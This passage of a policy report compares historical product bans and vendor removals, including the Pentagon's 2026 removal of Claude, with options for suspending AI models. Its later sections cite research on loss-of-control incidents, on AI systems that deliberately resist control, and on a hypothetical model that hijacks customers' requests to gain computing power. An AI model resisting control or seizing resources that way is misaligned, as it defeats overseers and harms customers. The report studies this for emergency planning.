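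The official responsible, Vinay Prasad, left the FDA within two days of the reversal. Biotech executives, patient groups and conservative allies of Trump had pressed for his removal, according to the Associated Press's *Ousted FDA vaccine chief Vinay Prasad is returning to the agency* (2025). The activist Laura Loomer campaigned against Prasad partly over old remarks about Trump, so Elevidys may not have been the only reason he left. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, denied that the White House had intervened to have Prasad fired (Fierce Pharma, *Vinay Prasad is back at the FDA after last month's surprise ouster*).

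On August 9 the health department announced that Prasad was coming back at the FDA's request (Cohrs Zhang, 2025, *Ousted vaccine regulator Vinay Prasad to return to FDA*). He left again at the end of April 2026. Other officials who saw this could reasonably conclude that they might lose their jobs for even asking a company to stop selling a product.

Part of the restriction remained. In November 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Elevidys for patients who can't walk and added its most prominent safety warning to the label. It also advised weekly liver tests for at least three months after treatment and ordered Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year. Sales were still declining in July 2026, even though the product had been allowed back on the market, according to Fidler (2026) in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

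### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (PBS, 2020). In each, a wrong reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

After the first crash, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on March 11, and Britain and the European Union followed on March 12. The same day, the FAA's acting head said there was no basis for a grounding. On March 13, a few hours after Canada, the FAA grounded the MAX too, citing new evidence that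 linked the two crashes.

The order kept the MAX out of service for 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history, according to Levin (2020). Boeing's shares lost half their value, and its chief executive lost his job in December 2019. Boeing kept predicting that the plane would return soon, until the FAA publicly called its timetable unrealistic.

The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) let the planes fly again only after airlines had completed the required repairs, maintenance and pilot retraining. The new software compares two sensors and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly. The magazine *Flying* reported that victims' families still thought the FAA was too close to Boeing.

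The order had been in force for a year, during a boom in air travel, when the pandemic began. The last eight months were easier because airlines had far more planes than they needed.

### The five cases compared

| Question | Saccharin | Interlock | TikTok | Elevidys | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people lost something after switching? | Millions would have | Drivers of 1974 cars, mostly a nuisance | Up to 200 million users would have | Few, but with a great deal at stake | Few passengers; airlines lost a lot |
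| Could they reach a substitute? | No | Only an older car | Similar apps, but without their followers | No other gene therapy | Yes, other aircraft |
| How visible was the harm? | Tumours in rats | Thousands of deaths, which few people blamed on the car | Partly secret, mostly a future risk | Three deaths, none in patients who could walk | 346 deaths in two crashes |
| Was the supplier domestic? | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
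| Who could give the order? | FDA, after a public procedure | NHTSA, by regulation | Congress, with the president to enforce it | FDA, which only made a request | FAA, immediately |
| What ended it? | An act of Congress | An act of Congress | A sale, after a year without enforcement | The FDA's change of mind, for patients who could walk | Repairs and pilot training |
| How long did it last? | It never took effect | 14 months | Half a day offline | Six days without shipments, for patients who could walk | 20 months |

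The supplier's nationality doesn't explain much about how long the bans lasted. Boeing is one of America's largest exporters and had many political allies in Washington, yet the order against it lasted longest. TikTok avoided a lasting ban even though it had a Chinese parent company.

### Why the grounding held

Deaths are the obvious explanation for why the 737 MAX was grounded while saccharin and TikTok stayed available. Its crashes killed 346 people, whereas nobody could name anyone whom saccharin or TikTok had killed. The FAA's behaviour supports this, since it kept the plane flying after estimating 15 future crashes and grounded it only after a second crash.

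Elevidys supports this explanation because the FDA's request had different results for two groups of patients. Boys who couldn't walk had died, and the restriction lasted for patients like them. None of the deaths was among patients who could walk, and for them the restriction collapsed in ten days. It was the same drug and the same agency, and neither group had another gene therapy to turn to. (The groups did differ in another way, because the evidence that the drug worked was weaker for patients who couldn't walk.)

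The interlock shows that deaths alone are not enough to make the public accept a restriction. Car crashes killed far more people each year than the 737 MAX ever did, but people blamed the driver, the road or bad luck rather than a car that could start with the belt undone. People could overlook an AI model's role in the same way. If a patient dies after criminals use a chatbot to attack a hospital, many people will blame the criminals or the hospital's old computers.

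The availability of substitutes explains the outcomes about as well. The US order grounded 74 of several thousand airliners, so most passengers could still get where they were going, although airlines cancelled many flights. Saccharin users would have had no replacement, and patients waiting for Elevidys had none. New-car buyers in 1974 could hardly avoid the interlock. TikTok fits less well, because Instagram and YouTube offered very similar videos. People who only watched could have switched in minutes, though businesses that had spent years building an audience could not have taken it with them.

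Pressure from regulators abroad helps explain why the FAA acted when it did. It probably helped keep the planes on the ground too, because a 737 MAX with American approval alone could not have flown to Canada or Europe. It made no such difference in other cases:

- Canada moved against saccharin on the same day as the FDA.
- India had banned TikTok in 2020.
- A committee of the EU's medicines regulator recommended against approving Elevidys three days before the FDA backed down.

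Foreign regulators had influence over the 737 MAX because airliners cross borders. They would probably have less influence over a US decision to lift an AI suspension, because an American chatbot doesn't need EU approval to serve users in the United States.

An exit condition might also have helped, because the FAA could point to it whenever Boeing or the airlines asked for the planes back. But the FAA worked out most of the requirements after it had grounded the planes. According to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency issued the final rules on repairs and training on the day it lifted the order. The TikTok ban had a much clearer condition from the start, a sale by a fixed date, and the president still didn't enforce the ban. A saccharin ban could not have had a technical condition, because saccharin is a single chemical that a manufacturer can't repair. An exit condition seems to help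 only officials who already want to keep a ban in place.

### Cyclamate, a ban that lasted

The FDA's earlier ban on cyclamate is a useful check because it closely resembled the saccharin proposal. Both sweeteners were popular, both were linked to bladder tumours in rats, and neither had any known human victims. On October 18, 1969, the government banned cyclamate from general use in food and drink, and in September 1970 it extended the ban to all products. The manufacturer, Abbott Laboratories, asked the FDA to reverse the decision. The FDA refused in 1980, and cyclamate is still illegal in American food.

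Cummings attributes the difference mainly to substitutes, since people who lost cyclamate could use saccharin. Coca-Cola had a new formula for one diet drink ready within days of the 1969 announcement, and soon advertised its drinks as free of cyclamate. Abbott found few allies, because the companies that might have joined it in opposing the ban had already stopped using cyclamate.

According to US Department of Agriculture figures that Cummings reproduces, cyclamate supplied about 30% of the artificial sweetening that Americans consumed in 1968, and saccharin supplied all of it by 1977. Total consumption of artificial sweetening fell by 29% between 1968 and 1971, so saccharin did not fully replace cyclamate at first, but people could still buy diet drinks.

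Public opinion of the two bans also differed. In a 1969 survey, 87% of people said they were grateful to the government for protecting them from cyclamate. Only 16% felt that way about the saccharin ban in 1977, and 69% thought the danger was exaggerated. Some of the change may be due to the FDA's statement about 800 cans, or to Americans losing trust in their government over the decade.

Canada banned saccharin in food and drink but still let people buy cyclamate to add at the table, and the saccharin ban lasted until 2014. The United States had banned cyclamate while keeping saccharin, and that ban held too. The comparison is imperfect because Canadian pharmacies also went on selling saccharin, and diet drinks were a much bigger business in the United States.

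Timing may also have mattered. The government announced the cyclamate decision on a Saturday and began removing the sweetener at once, whereas the saccharin ban was only a proposal, which left the industry months to organise. But the Elevidys request didn't last, even though it took effect within four days.

These cases suggest, as a rough rule, that a restriction lasts if people have a good substitute or can trace deaths to the product. Cyclamate users had a substitute. The Elevidys restriction that lasted followed deaths in the group it covered, and the 737 MAX grounding met both conditions. The restrictions that failed met neither, if Instagram and YouTube count as poor substitutes for TikTok.

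The June 2026 order against Anthropic also fits the rule. Fable 5 had no publicly known victims, but its users could still use Opus 4.8, and the order held for 18 days. Similarly, officials could probably keep Alder 2 off for a while if Alder 1 and rival chatbots stayed on. Suspending every chatbot before people could trace any deaths to AI would look much more like the saccharin ban.

It is easy to find a rule that fits so few cases after the fact, particularly when one of them depends on how good a substitute Instagram is. The 737 MAX was also an unusual popular product, because airlines wanted to keep it but passengers had no attachment to it. After two crashes many passengers were afraid to board one, and nobody mobilised them to demand its return.

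Famous cases also make bans seem more likely to fail than they are, because a ban that Congress overturns after a flood of angry letters is more likely to get into the history books than one that people grumble about for a week. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission announces hundreds of recalls a year, and few people could name one. Restrictions on ordinary products therefore fail much less often than four times out of five, though it is hard to say how much less often when millions of people depend on the product.

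### When a reversal was right

Reversing a decision to ban a product is a failure only if the danger was real. Scientists later found that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a reaction in their urine that does not occur in people. In 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. The Environmental Protection Agency has since dropped it from its own list of hazardous substances, as Reason's *Saccharin Saga* recounts. If the ban had gone ahead, Americans would have lost their only artificial sweetener for no benefit.

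Nobody in Congress could have known this in 1977. Seven years later, Cummings still thought that further research had strengthened the case against saccharin, and he saw its staying on the market as a failure to protect the public. The reversal therefore has to be judged by what Congress knew at the time. By that standard, the 1977 act was a reasonable compromise, even if the letters influenced it more than the science did. It warned consumers, paid for more research and let the FDA act on new evidence.

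The cyclamate case shows that a ban's survival doesn't prove it was right. By 1984 studies had "virtually exonerated" cyclamate, in Cummings's words, but the FDA had little reason to admit a mistake when people could use something else. A good substitute makes a restriction easier to keep, whether or not it is justified. If officials suspended an AI model on weak evidence and its users moved to a rival without complaint, the officials might face little pressure to re-examine that evidence.

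Congress was wrong to give up as much protection as the interlock offered. Seat belts reduce a front-seat passenger's risk of dying in a crash by nearly half, and in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. Public resistance to belts did not last, though. States began requiring drivers to wear them in 1984, starting with New York, and today about nine in ten people in front seats do. Drivers may have had a fair complaint about the interlock, but Congress could have looked for a less irritating way to get them to buckle up instead of leaving them with an eight-second buzzer.

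For Elevidys, the narrower restriction may well have been the right one. It covered patients like those who had died and left the drug available to those for whom the evidence of benefit was stronger. But the FDA changed its position in ten days without explaining what it had learned about the three deaths, so patients could not tell whether the drug was safer for them than officials had feared or whether officials had given in to pressure.

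TikTok is the hardest case to judge because much of the evidence is secret. It is therefore hard to tell whether Trump left Americans exposed for a year to a danger as serious as Congress believed, or whether even the half-day shutdown was too long. Nothing publicly known about the danger changed between the Supreme Court's ruling on a Friday and the app's return that Sunday.

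## Removing a supplier that customers have built into their systems

Many organisations use an AI model they didn't choose, because it came inside software they bought for another purpose, whereas people who used saccharin or TikTok knew they were using it. Vendor removal is an order to stop using a supplier whose product is already built into customers' systems. Most of the work falls on the customers, who have to find the product, replace it, test the replacement and pay for it all.

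### What a hospital would have to do

Suppose a hospital has never signed a contract with Alder, the hypothetical AI company from earlier sections, but uses four products built on Alder 2, each from a different firm. One turns doctors' dictation into notes, one drafts replies to patients, one suggests billing codes, and one moves urgent scans to the top of the radiologists' list. The government then orders hospitals to stop using Alder's models.

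The hospital's technology staff ask every software supplier which AI models its products use. Three of the four firms answer within a week. The fourth, the billing firm, doesn't know because it buys part of its software from a subcontractor, and it takes three weeks to find out.

The hospital can't replace the model itself. Each firm has to connect its product to another model and rewrite the instructions it had tuned for Alder 2. It has to do this for its other customers too, so the hospital may have to wait its turn.

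The hospital then has to test the new model. Its notes might read just as well but leave out allergies more often, and doctors would only discover this by checking a large sample. For the scan tool, checks by the hospital's own staff aren't enough. American law generally treats such software as a medical device, so a version with a different model may need new clearance from the FDA.

| Product | Weeks to find | Weeks to replace | Weeks to test | Total |
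|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Replies to patients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Billing codes | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Urgent scans | 1 | 6 | 20 | 27 |

These figures are invented. Work on the four products can go on at the same time, so the hospital finishes after 27 weeks, when the last one is ready. The other three are ready within eight weeks.

The cost depends heavily on whether the hospital can keep using Alder 2 while it changes software. If it can't, radiologists have to sort the scans by hand. At 20 extra hours a week and $200 an hour, that comes to $108,000 over 27 weeks, on top of the cost of any new software. If the order allows 27 weeks for the change, the hospital avoids the $108,000.

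### Kaspersky's antivirus software

Kaspersky is a Russian company whose antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and regularly fetches updates from the company's servers. American officials feared that Russia could use this access to spy or plant malicious code. Kaspersky said it would not help any government do so.

The US government first removed Kaspersky software from its own computers. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave agencies 90 days to begin, and Congress later required them to finish by October 1, 2018. The software was hard to find because some of it was built into other companies' products. The department's order did not cover this embedded code, but the law did. The Daily Beast reported in May 2018 that officials thought the deadline was impossible to meet because so much network equipment contained the code.

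On June 20, 2024, the Commerce Department announced a ban on Kaspersky software that also covered private customers. The company had to stop new sales on July 20 and updates on September 29. People could keep using the program without penalty, but antivirus software that gets no updates soon stops recognising new threats.

Kaspersky closed its American business and arranged for about a million customers to move to UltraAV, a product of the American firm Pango. In September an update deleted Kaspersky's program from many Windows computers and installed UltraAV in its place. Kaspersky had sent emails about the move, but BleepingComputer reported that some customers were alarmed to find an unfamiliar program and had trouble removing it.

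The ban took effect on time, largely because the departing supplier installed the replacement itself. This worked for home computers, where one antivirus program can do much the same job as another. But a hospital could hardly let Alder replace its medical-notes model overnight without checking the new one.

### Huawei and ZTE equipment in phone networks

Huawei is a Chinese company that makes equipment for phone networks. In July 2020 the British government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of that year and to remove all of it by the end of 2027. The government estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

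Ministers allowed more than seven years because the phone companies had warned them against hurrying. A few days before the announcement, a BT executive told a parliamentary committee that removing Huawei within three years would mean "blackouts" for customers. Engineers had to visit thousands of masts, and Ericsson and Nokia were the only other large suppliers that Britain's networks used.

The core of a network, which routes calls and data, had an earlier deadline of January 28, 2023. In October 2022, when ministers turned the policy into legally binding orders, they moved that date to December 31, 2023, to give companies time to avoid outages, but kept the 2027 deadline. BT still missed the December 2023 deadline for some of its older 2G and 3G services.

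In the United States, the main problem was money. Many small rural phone companies had bought Huawei or ZTE equipment because it was cheap. Congress ordered them to replace it, promised to pay, and gave each company a year from its first payment to finish. But Congress provided only $1.9 billion, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, put the reasonable cost at $4.98 billion. In July 2022 the FCC announced that it could cover only about 40% of each company's costs.

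By 2024, almost 40% of the companies could not finish replacing the equipment without more money, according to the FCC. Some had to choose between keeping equipment the government considered dangerous and switching off parts of their network. Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, almost two and a half years after the FCC announced the shortfall. Replacement work continued in 2025.

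### The order to stop using Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that at a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to blacklist Anthropic if it did not agree by that Friday. He also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

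On Friday, February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months. Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. The government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries, according to AP's *US agencies told to drop Anthropic AI chatbot*. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to their military work. A Pentagon memo of March 5 gave the department's offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.

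Civilian agencies quickly cut off access to Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools. At least one agency was still working out what it would lose. On March 2, with a shutdown of Claude under way, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

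Government lawyers later described the agencies' actions as choosing among "optional AI models". If that is right, little essential civilian work depended on Claude, which would explain how agencies could drop it within days.

Contractors had more trouble. Their trade associations told the court about cancelled contracts and companies that had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model to keep serving the FDA. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what would happen to them if they remained customers.

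Some of this disruption came from not knowing what the order covered. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers later told the court contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing military software. Hegseth's announcement had suggested neither exception.

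### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations on March 26. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and change suppliers in the ordinary way.

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also doubted that officials had ever believed the danger was real, because the day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close" to a new contract.

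A federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that Anthropic faced only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a pause would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

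Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant one, but the court had not decided by November 20.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin found that the government had shown no urgent need to act before Anthropic could respond. The appeals court, applying a different law, accepted that the Pentagon had urgent reasons to act. An official with good evidence of an imminent attack would have a stronger case for urgency than the Pentagon had in either court.

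### The Pentagon leaves and other agencies return

The Pentagon took longer than the civilian agencies because it had built Claude into Maven, a system that the software company Palantir runs to sort and analyse intelligence. On June 8, more than three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to find and remove Anthropic's products by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

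On September 10, Emil Michael, the official in charge of moving the Pentagon's classified AI work off Anthropic, said the move was about 90% complete (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September. In early October, BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

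The Pentagon finished removing Claude about a month late. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article based on the BBC's reporting, says the delay happened because Claude was in several different systems. But Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) says that nobody has explained the delay. Litigation probably did not cause it, because neither court stopped the Pentagon from changing suppliers.

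Outside the Pentagon, Trump's permanent ban was in force for 27 days, until Lin's order of March 26. On October 27 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced a 40% discount on Claude. Agencies don't have to commit to a minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*), so they could also leave again cheaply. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), about 500 federal, state and local government organisations now use Claude, and weekly users of its government version have grown about eightfold since February.

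In December 2026, then, the Pentagon has replaced Claude, while other parts of the same government are buying more of it.

### How long each removal took

| Removal | Time allowed | What happened | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, American public | About 100 days | Sales and updates ended on time | None |
| Huawei, core of British networks | Until January 2023 | Ministers added 11 months, and BT missed the new date for some old services | Substitutes took years to install safely |
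| Huawei and ZTE, small American networks | One year from each company's first payment | Work was still going on in 2025 | Cost: Congress left a gap of $3.08 billion |
| Claude, Pentagon | About six months | About seven months | Claude was in several systems |
| Claude, civilian agencies | None | Many switched it off within days, but a court suspended the ban after 27 | Litigation |

The deadlines that slipped furthest were for physical equipment. A shortage of money can make a one-year job take much longer, even when everyone agrees that the equipment should go. Britain avoided this problem by making its phone companies pay, but they are much larger than the rural American ones. BT expected to spend about £500 million.

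Only the Claude removals suffered a serious setback in court. Kaspersky and Huawei also sued over American restrictions, but lost. Foreign companies can win such cases, but an American company can more easily claim the constitutional rights to free speech and fair procedure that Lin's ruling relied on.

Removing a foreign supplier is also easier politically, because few of its employees vote in the country that removes it and domestic rivals may gain its customers. A distant deadline helps too, because customers can replace much of the equipment when it wears out, and the politicians who set the date may have left office before it arrives. The British Conservative government that set a 2027 deadline for removing Huawei equipment left office in 2024.

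### A model is easier to replace than a phone mast

An AI company could fairly object that phone networks are a poor guide to AI. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers and customers reach it over the internet, so switching to another may require only new software, without the work on masts that replacing phone network equipment involves.

The Pentagon's experience supports this. It replaced Claude in about seven months, while Britain allowed seven and a half years to remove Huawei. It finished most of the work earlier, including the work on Maven, probably the best-known system involved. Michael said the change had "been great" and that soldiers using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude. However, he was defending his own decision, and his department was still fighting Anthropic in court.

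A less enthusiastic official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. This official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot platform, which couldn't run agents or connect to email. The comparison therefore suggests that the software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. It doesn't show that the replacement models were worse.

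Individual users can switch much faster, as programmers did when they lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. A company that already pays for two models and has tested its product with both might also switch within hours.

The Pentagon also had plenty of money and several AI companies eager for its business, advantages that an ordinary hospital lacks. But it had to move classified systems, which require unusually strict checks. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for top-secret work, and it tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations. A hospital wouldn't need that vetting, but it would have to test for patient safety.

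Hosted models therefore shorten the replacement step much more than the finding or testing steps. In the hypothetical hospital, the scan tool would still take about 21 weeks even if every firm could connect a new model in one day.

### When there are only hours

The removals that went well gave customers weeks or months to prepare, but an emergency order can't allow that much time because the harm would continue while they prepared. In the earlier test case, criminals used Alder 2 to attack hospitals and did $10 million of damage a day. If the government gave Alder's customers 180 days to leave, as the Pentagon gave its own offices, and the attacks continued at the same rate, the criminals would do another $1.8 billion of damage.

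Governments have had to soften abrupt orders when people already relied on the supplier. In May 2019 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. Within days it issued a 90-day licence so that rural networks could keep running and existing phones could still get updates. The department kept renewing it until August 2020, which protected customers but left the equipment in use for another 15 months.

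ZTE got no such relief in April 2018, when the Commerce Department banned it from buying American parts for seven years. The department had found that ZTE broke a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks. President Trump intervened, and the department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its leadership. The order was a punishment rather than an emergency measure, but it shows that an abrupt order can be hard to sustain even against a foreign company.

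A long phase-out can also undermine the government's claim that a product is dangerous. If officials let the military use a model for six more months, a judge may reasonably ask how urgent the danger is. The delay can be justified, since removing a model from an intelligence system overnight might be more dangerous than leaving it in. But officials would need to show that they had compared the two risks, and Lin found no record of which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

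With only hours to comply with a suspension order, a hospital would have to work by hand, use a second model that it had already tested, or ask for permission to keep using the first. Banks may be better prepared, because many already have to plan for the loss of an important technology supplier. Officials would need weeks to find out how many hospitals have a tested second model, so they would have to do it before an emergency.

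An order to the AI company might also not stop every copy of the model. Anthropic could cut off the public's access to Fable 5 in June because it controlled that access. But once the models it had supplied for the Pentagon's systems were in place, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" them, according to evidence that the government did not rebut. To stop a model on systems like these, the government would have to order the customers, or the firms that run the systems for them, to switch off their copies. That would be easy if officials had a list of those customers, but without one they would again have to ask every software supplier which model its products use.

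## Backup systems, exemptions and compensation

A hospital that has already tested a second AI model loses much less when the government suspends its usual one, and the official who ordered the suspension will probably get fewer complaints. In the earlier blame calculation, if preparation cut the minister's expected loss from 12 points of approval to 3, the minister would suspend Alder 2 once the chance of disaster reached 10%, instead of 40%.

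### Planning to withdraw a model before releasing it

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, published one of the first detailed plans for restricting an AI model after its release. They argued that testing before release will always miss some dangers, partly because users and developers keep finding ways to make a released model more capable. Their plan is for AI companies, which they advised to prepare five kinds of "deployment correction":

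- **Users:** block suspicious accounts, or keep access only for an approved list.
- **Frequency:** cap the number of requests per hour.
- **Capabilities:** filter dangerous answers, or stop the model from acting by itself.
- **Uses:** forbid high-stakes applications, such as driving a car.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model, cut the power to its computers or destroy it.

The work has four stages. A company first prepares by deciding which events will trigger a correction, who can order one, and what customers will use instead of the model. It then monitors the model, corrects it if a trigger occurs, and tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, before restoring it.

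O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as customers built products on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before people depended on either. The plan also works only while the developer controls access, because a company can't recall a model that anyone can download and run.

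### Later plans for emergencies

The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the two US House of Representatives bills on emergency powers, calls its milder measures a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". It would require a company to tell users, as far as practicable, about an order and how it might affect them. Officials writing the rules would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill provides no compensation.

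Other research covers how to prepare for loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that AI companies set rules for escalating an incident and practise them regularly. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

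Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different responses to accidents and to AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidents, such as several AI systems triggering one another faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. If a system resists control, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed the threat was gone.

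Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the country can cope, so secure supplies of food, medicine and power would make AI emergencies less dangerous. Nobody has tested this for AI, but it fits the history of artificial sweeteners in the United States, where the only ban that lasted was the one that left people a substitute.

### Falling back to an older model

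An older model helps most when it does the job nearly as well, as Opus 4.8 did for programmers in June 2026. It helps less when the customer's software can't use it. For example, a product that sends a model long documents will fail if the older model can only read short ones. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require backups for critical uses, but admit that some customers will build inadequate ones anyway.

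A more serious problem is that the older model may have the same flaw. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented case in which a model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts it down and refuses to bring back earlier models until it knows whether they would do the same. The same doubt applies to the real June case. If other public models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, as Anthropic said, moving everyone to Opus 4.8 did little to reduce that danger.

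A shared flaw also weakens the political case for a fallback. If criminals could use Alder 1 for most of the same attacks, suspending Alder 2 might remove only a quarter of the risk. Even a minister who expected to lose just 3 points would then wait until the chance of disaster reached 30% before suspending it. A rival company's model is less likely to share the flaw, but connecting to it takes more work.

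### Disabling only the dangerous capability

Turning off Alder 2's agent mode would not affect people who only use chat or dictation. But criminals could still ask the model for instructions and carry out the attack more slowly themselves.

This measure can block too much or too little. Anthropic's new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often after the June order. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse a request steers it away from the dangerous answer without removing the underlying ability, so somebody may later find a jailbreak that makes it usable again. The harmful and harmless uses of some capabilities are also hard to separate. For example, finding a flaw in a hospital's software is the same task whether the person asking wants to repair it or exploit it.

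### Exempting essential users

An exemption lets hospitals, emergency services and power companies keep using a model that is suspended for everyone else. This protects the people who would be hurt most by a suspension, but it leaves the model running where a failure would do the most harm.

Three invented cases from O'Brien and colleagues show when exempting critical customers is a good idea. In the first, people misuse AI agents for hacking and political interference, and the company caps requests from everyone except approved safety-critical customers. This works because the approved customers aren't causing the trouble. In the second, attackers have learned to get past the model's filters. The company considers exempting approved customers but realises that the attackers could break into their accounts, so it removes all access. In the third, the model itself hijacks requests. An automatic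 limit cuts off most customers, but the exempt ones keep getting unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests until staff shut the model down completely. An exemption is therefore much safer when the danger comes from other users than when it comes from the model.

Officials also need the list before the emergency. A hospital may use Alder 2 through a billing firm's subcontractor, in which case exempting the hospital's own account would not keep the billing software running. Many organisations will say they are essential, and disputes over the list can turn bitter. Anthropic and the administration, for example, quarrelled over access to an earlier Mythos model.

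### Notice and rehearsals

Even a few hours' notice would let a clinic finish the day's records and print the next day's appointments. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies contact safety-critical customers first, and sort customers into groups beforehand so they know whom to call. But the model keeps running during the notice period, and attackers may also learn of the planned suspension. In the earlier test case, where attacks on hospitals did $10 million of damage a day, six hours' notice would allow about $2.5 million more damage. Officials could avoid much of that by cutting off suspicious accounts at once and giving notice only to the rest.

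A rehearsal reduces losses for customers who find and fix a problem. A hospital might switch one ward to its backup for an afternoon and discover that nobody has the password. Rehearsals don't make the dangerous model any safer. An easy rehearsal can also give false confidence, since a backup that works for one ward may fail when every hospital in the country switches to it.

Officials need practice as well. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. These exercises can reveal that nobody knows who should sign an order, but not whether a hospital's software will work the next morning.

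### Compensation

Compensation is the only one of these measures that doesn't require letting some of the danger continue. It works best for financial losses, such as those from a software firm's missed deadline, but it can't make up for a delayed diagnosis. It may also reduce electoral backlash, though the evidence for this, from Milan's car ban, is weak.

Who pays for the losses from a suspension can affect how companies and officials act. If the AI company has to pay, it may hide a problem or resist an order to suspend the service. O'Brien and colleagues warn that guarantees of uninterrupted service could push a company to restore a dangerous model too early, and suggest exceptions for emergencies. Under such an exception, however, customers bear the loss. If the government pays, officials may hesitate because of the cost, or promise more than the legislature provides, as happened with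 the small American phone companies that had to remove Huawei equipment.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that AI companies could share the cost, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance per year of a suspension that costs $400 million. The club would pay out an average of $200 million a year, so each company would contribute $20 million a year. A careless company could rely on the others to pay for its mistakes, so the club would need to charge riskier members more or refuse to cover them. The club would also have to pass some of the money on to customers such as the hospital, which would otherwise get nothing.

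### What banks already have to do

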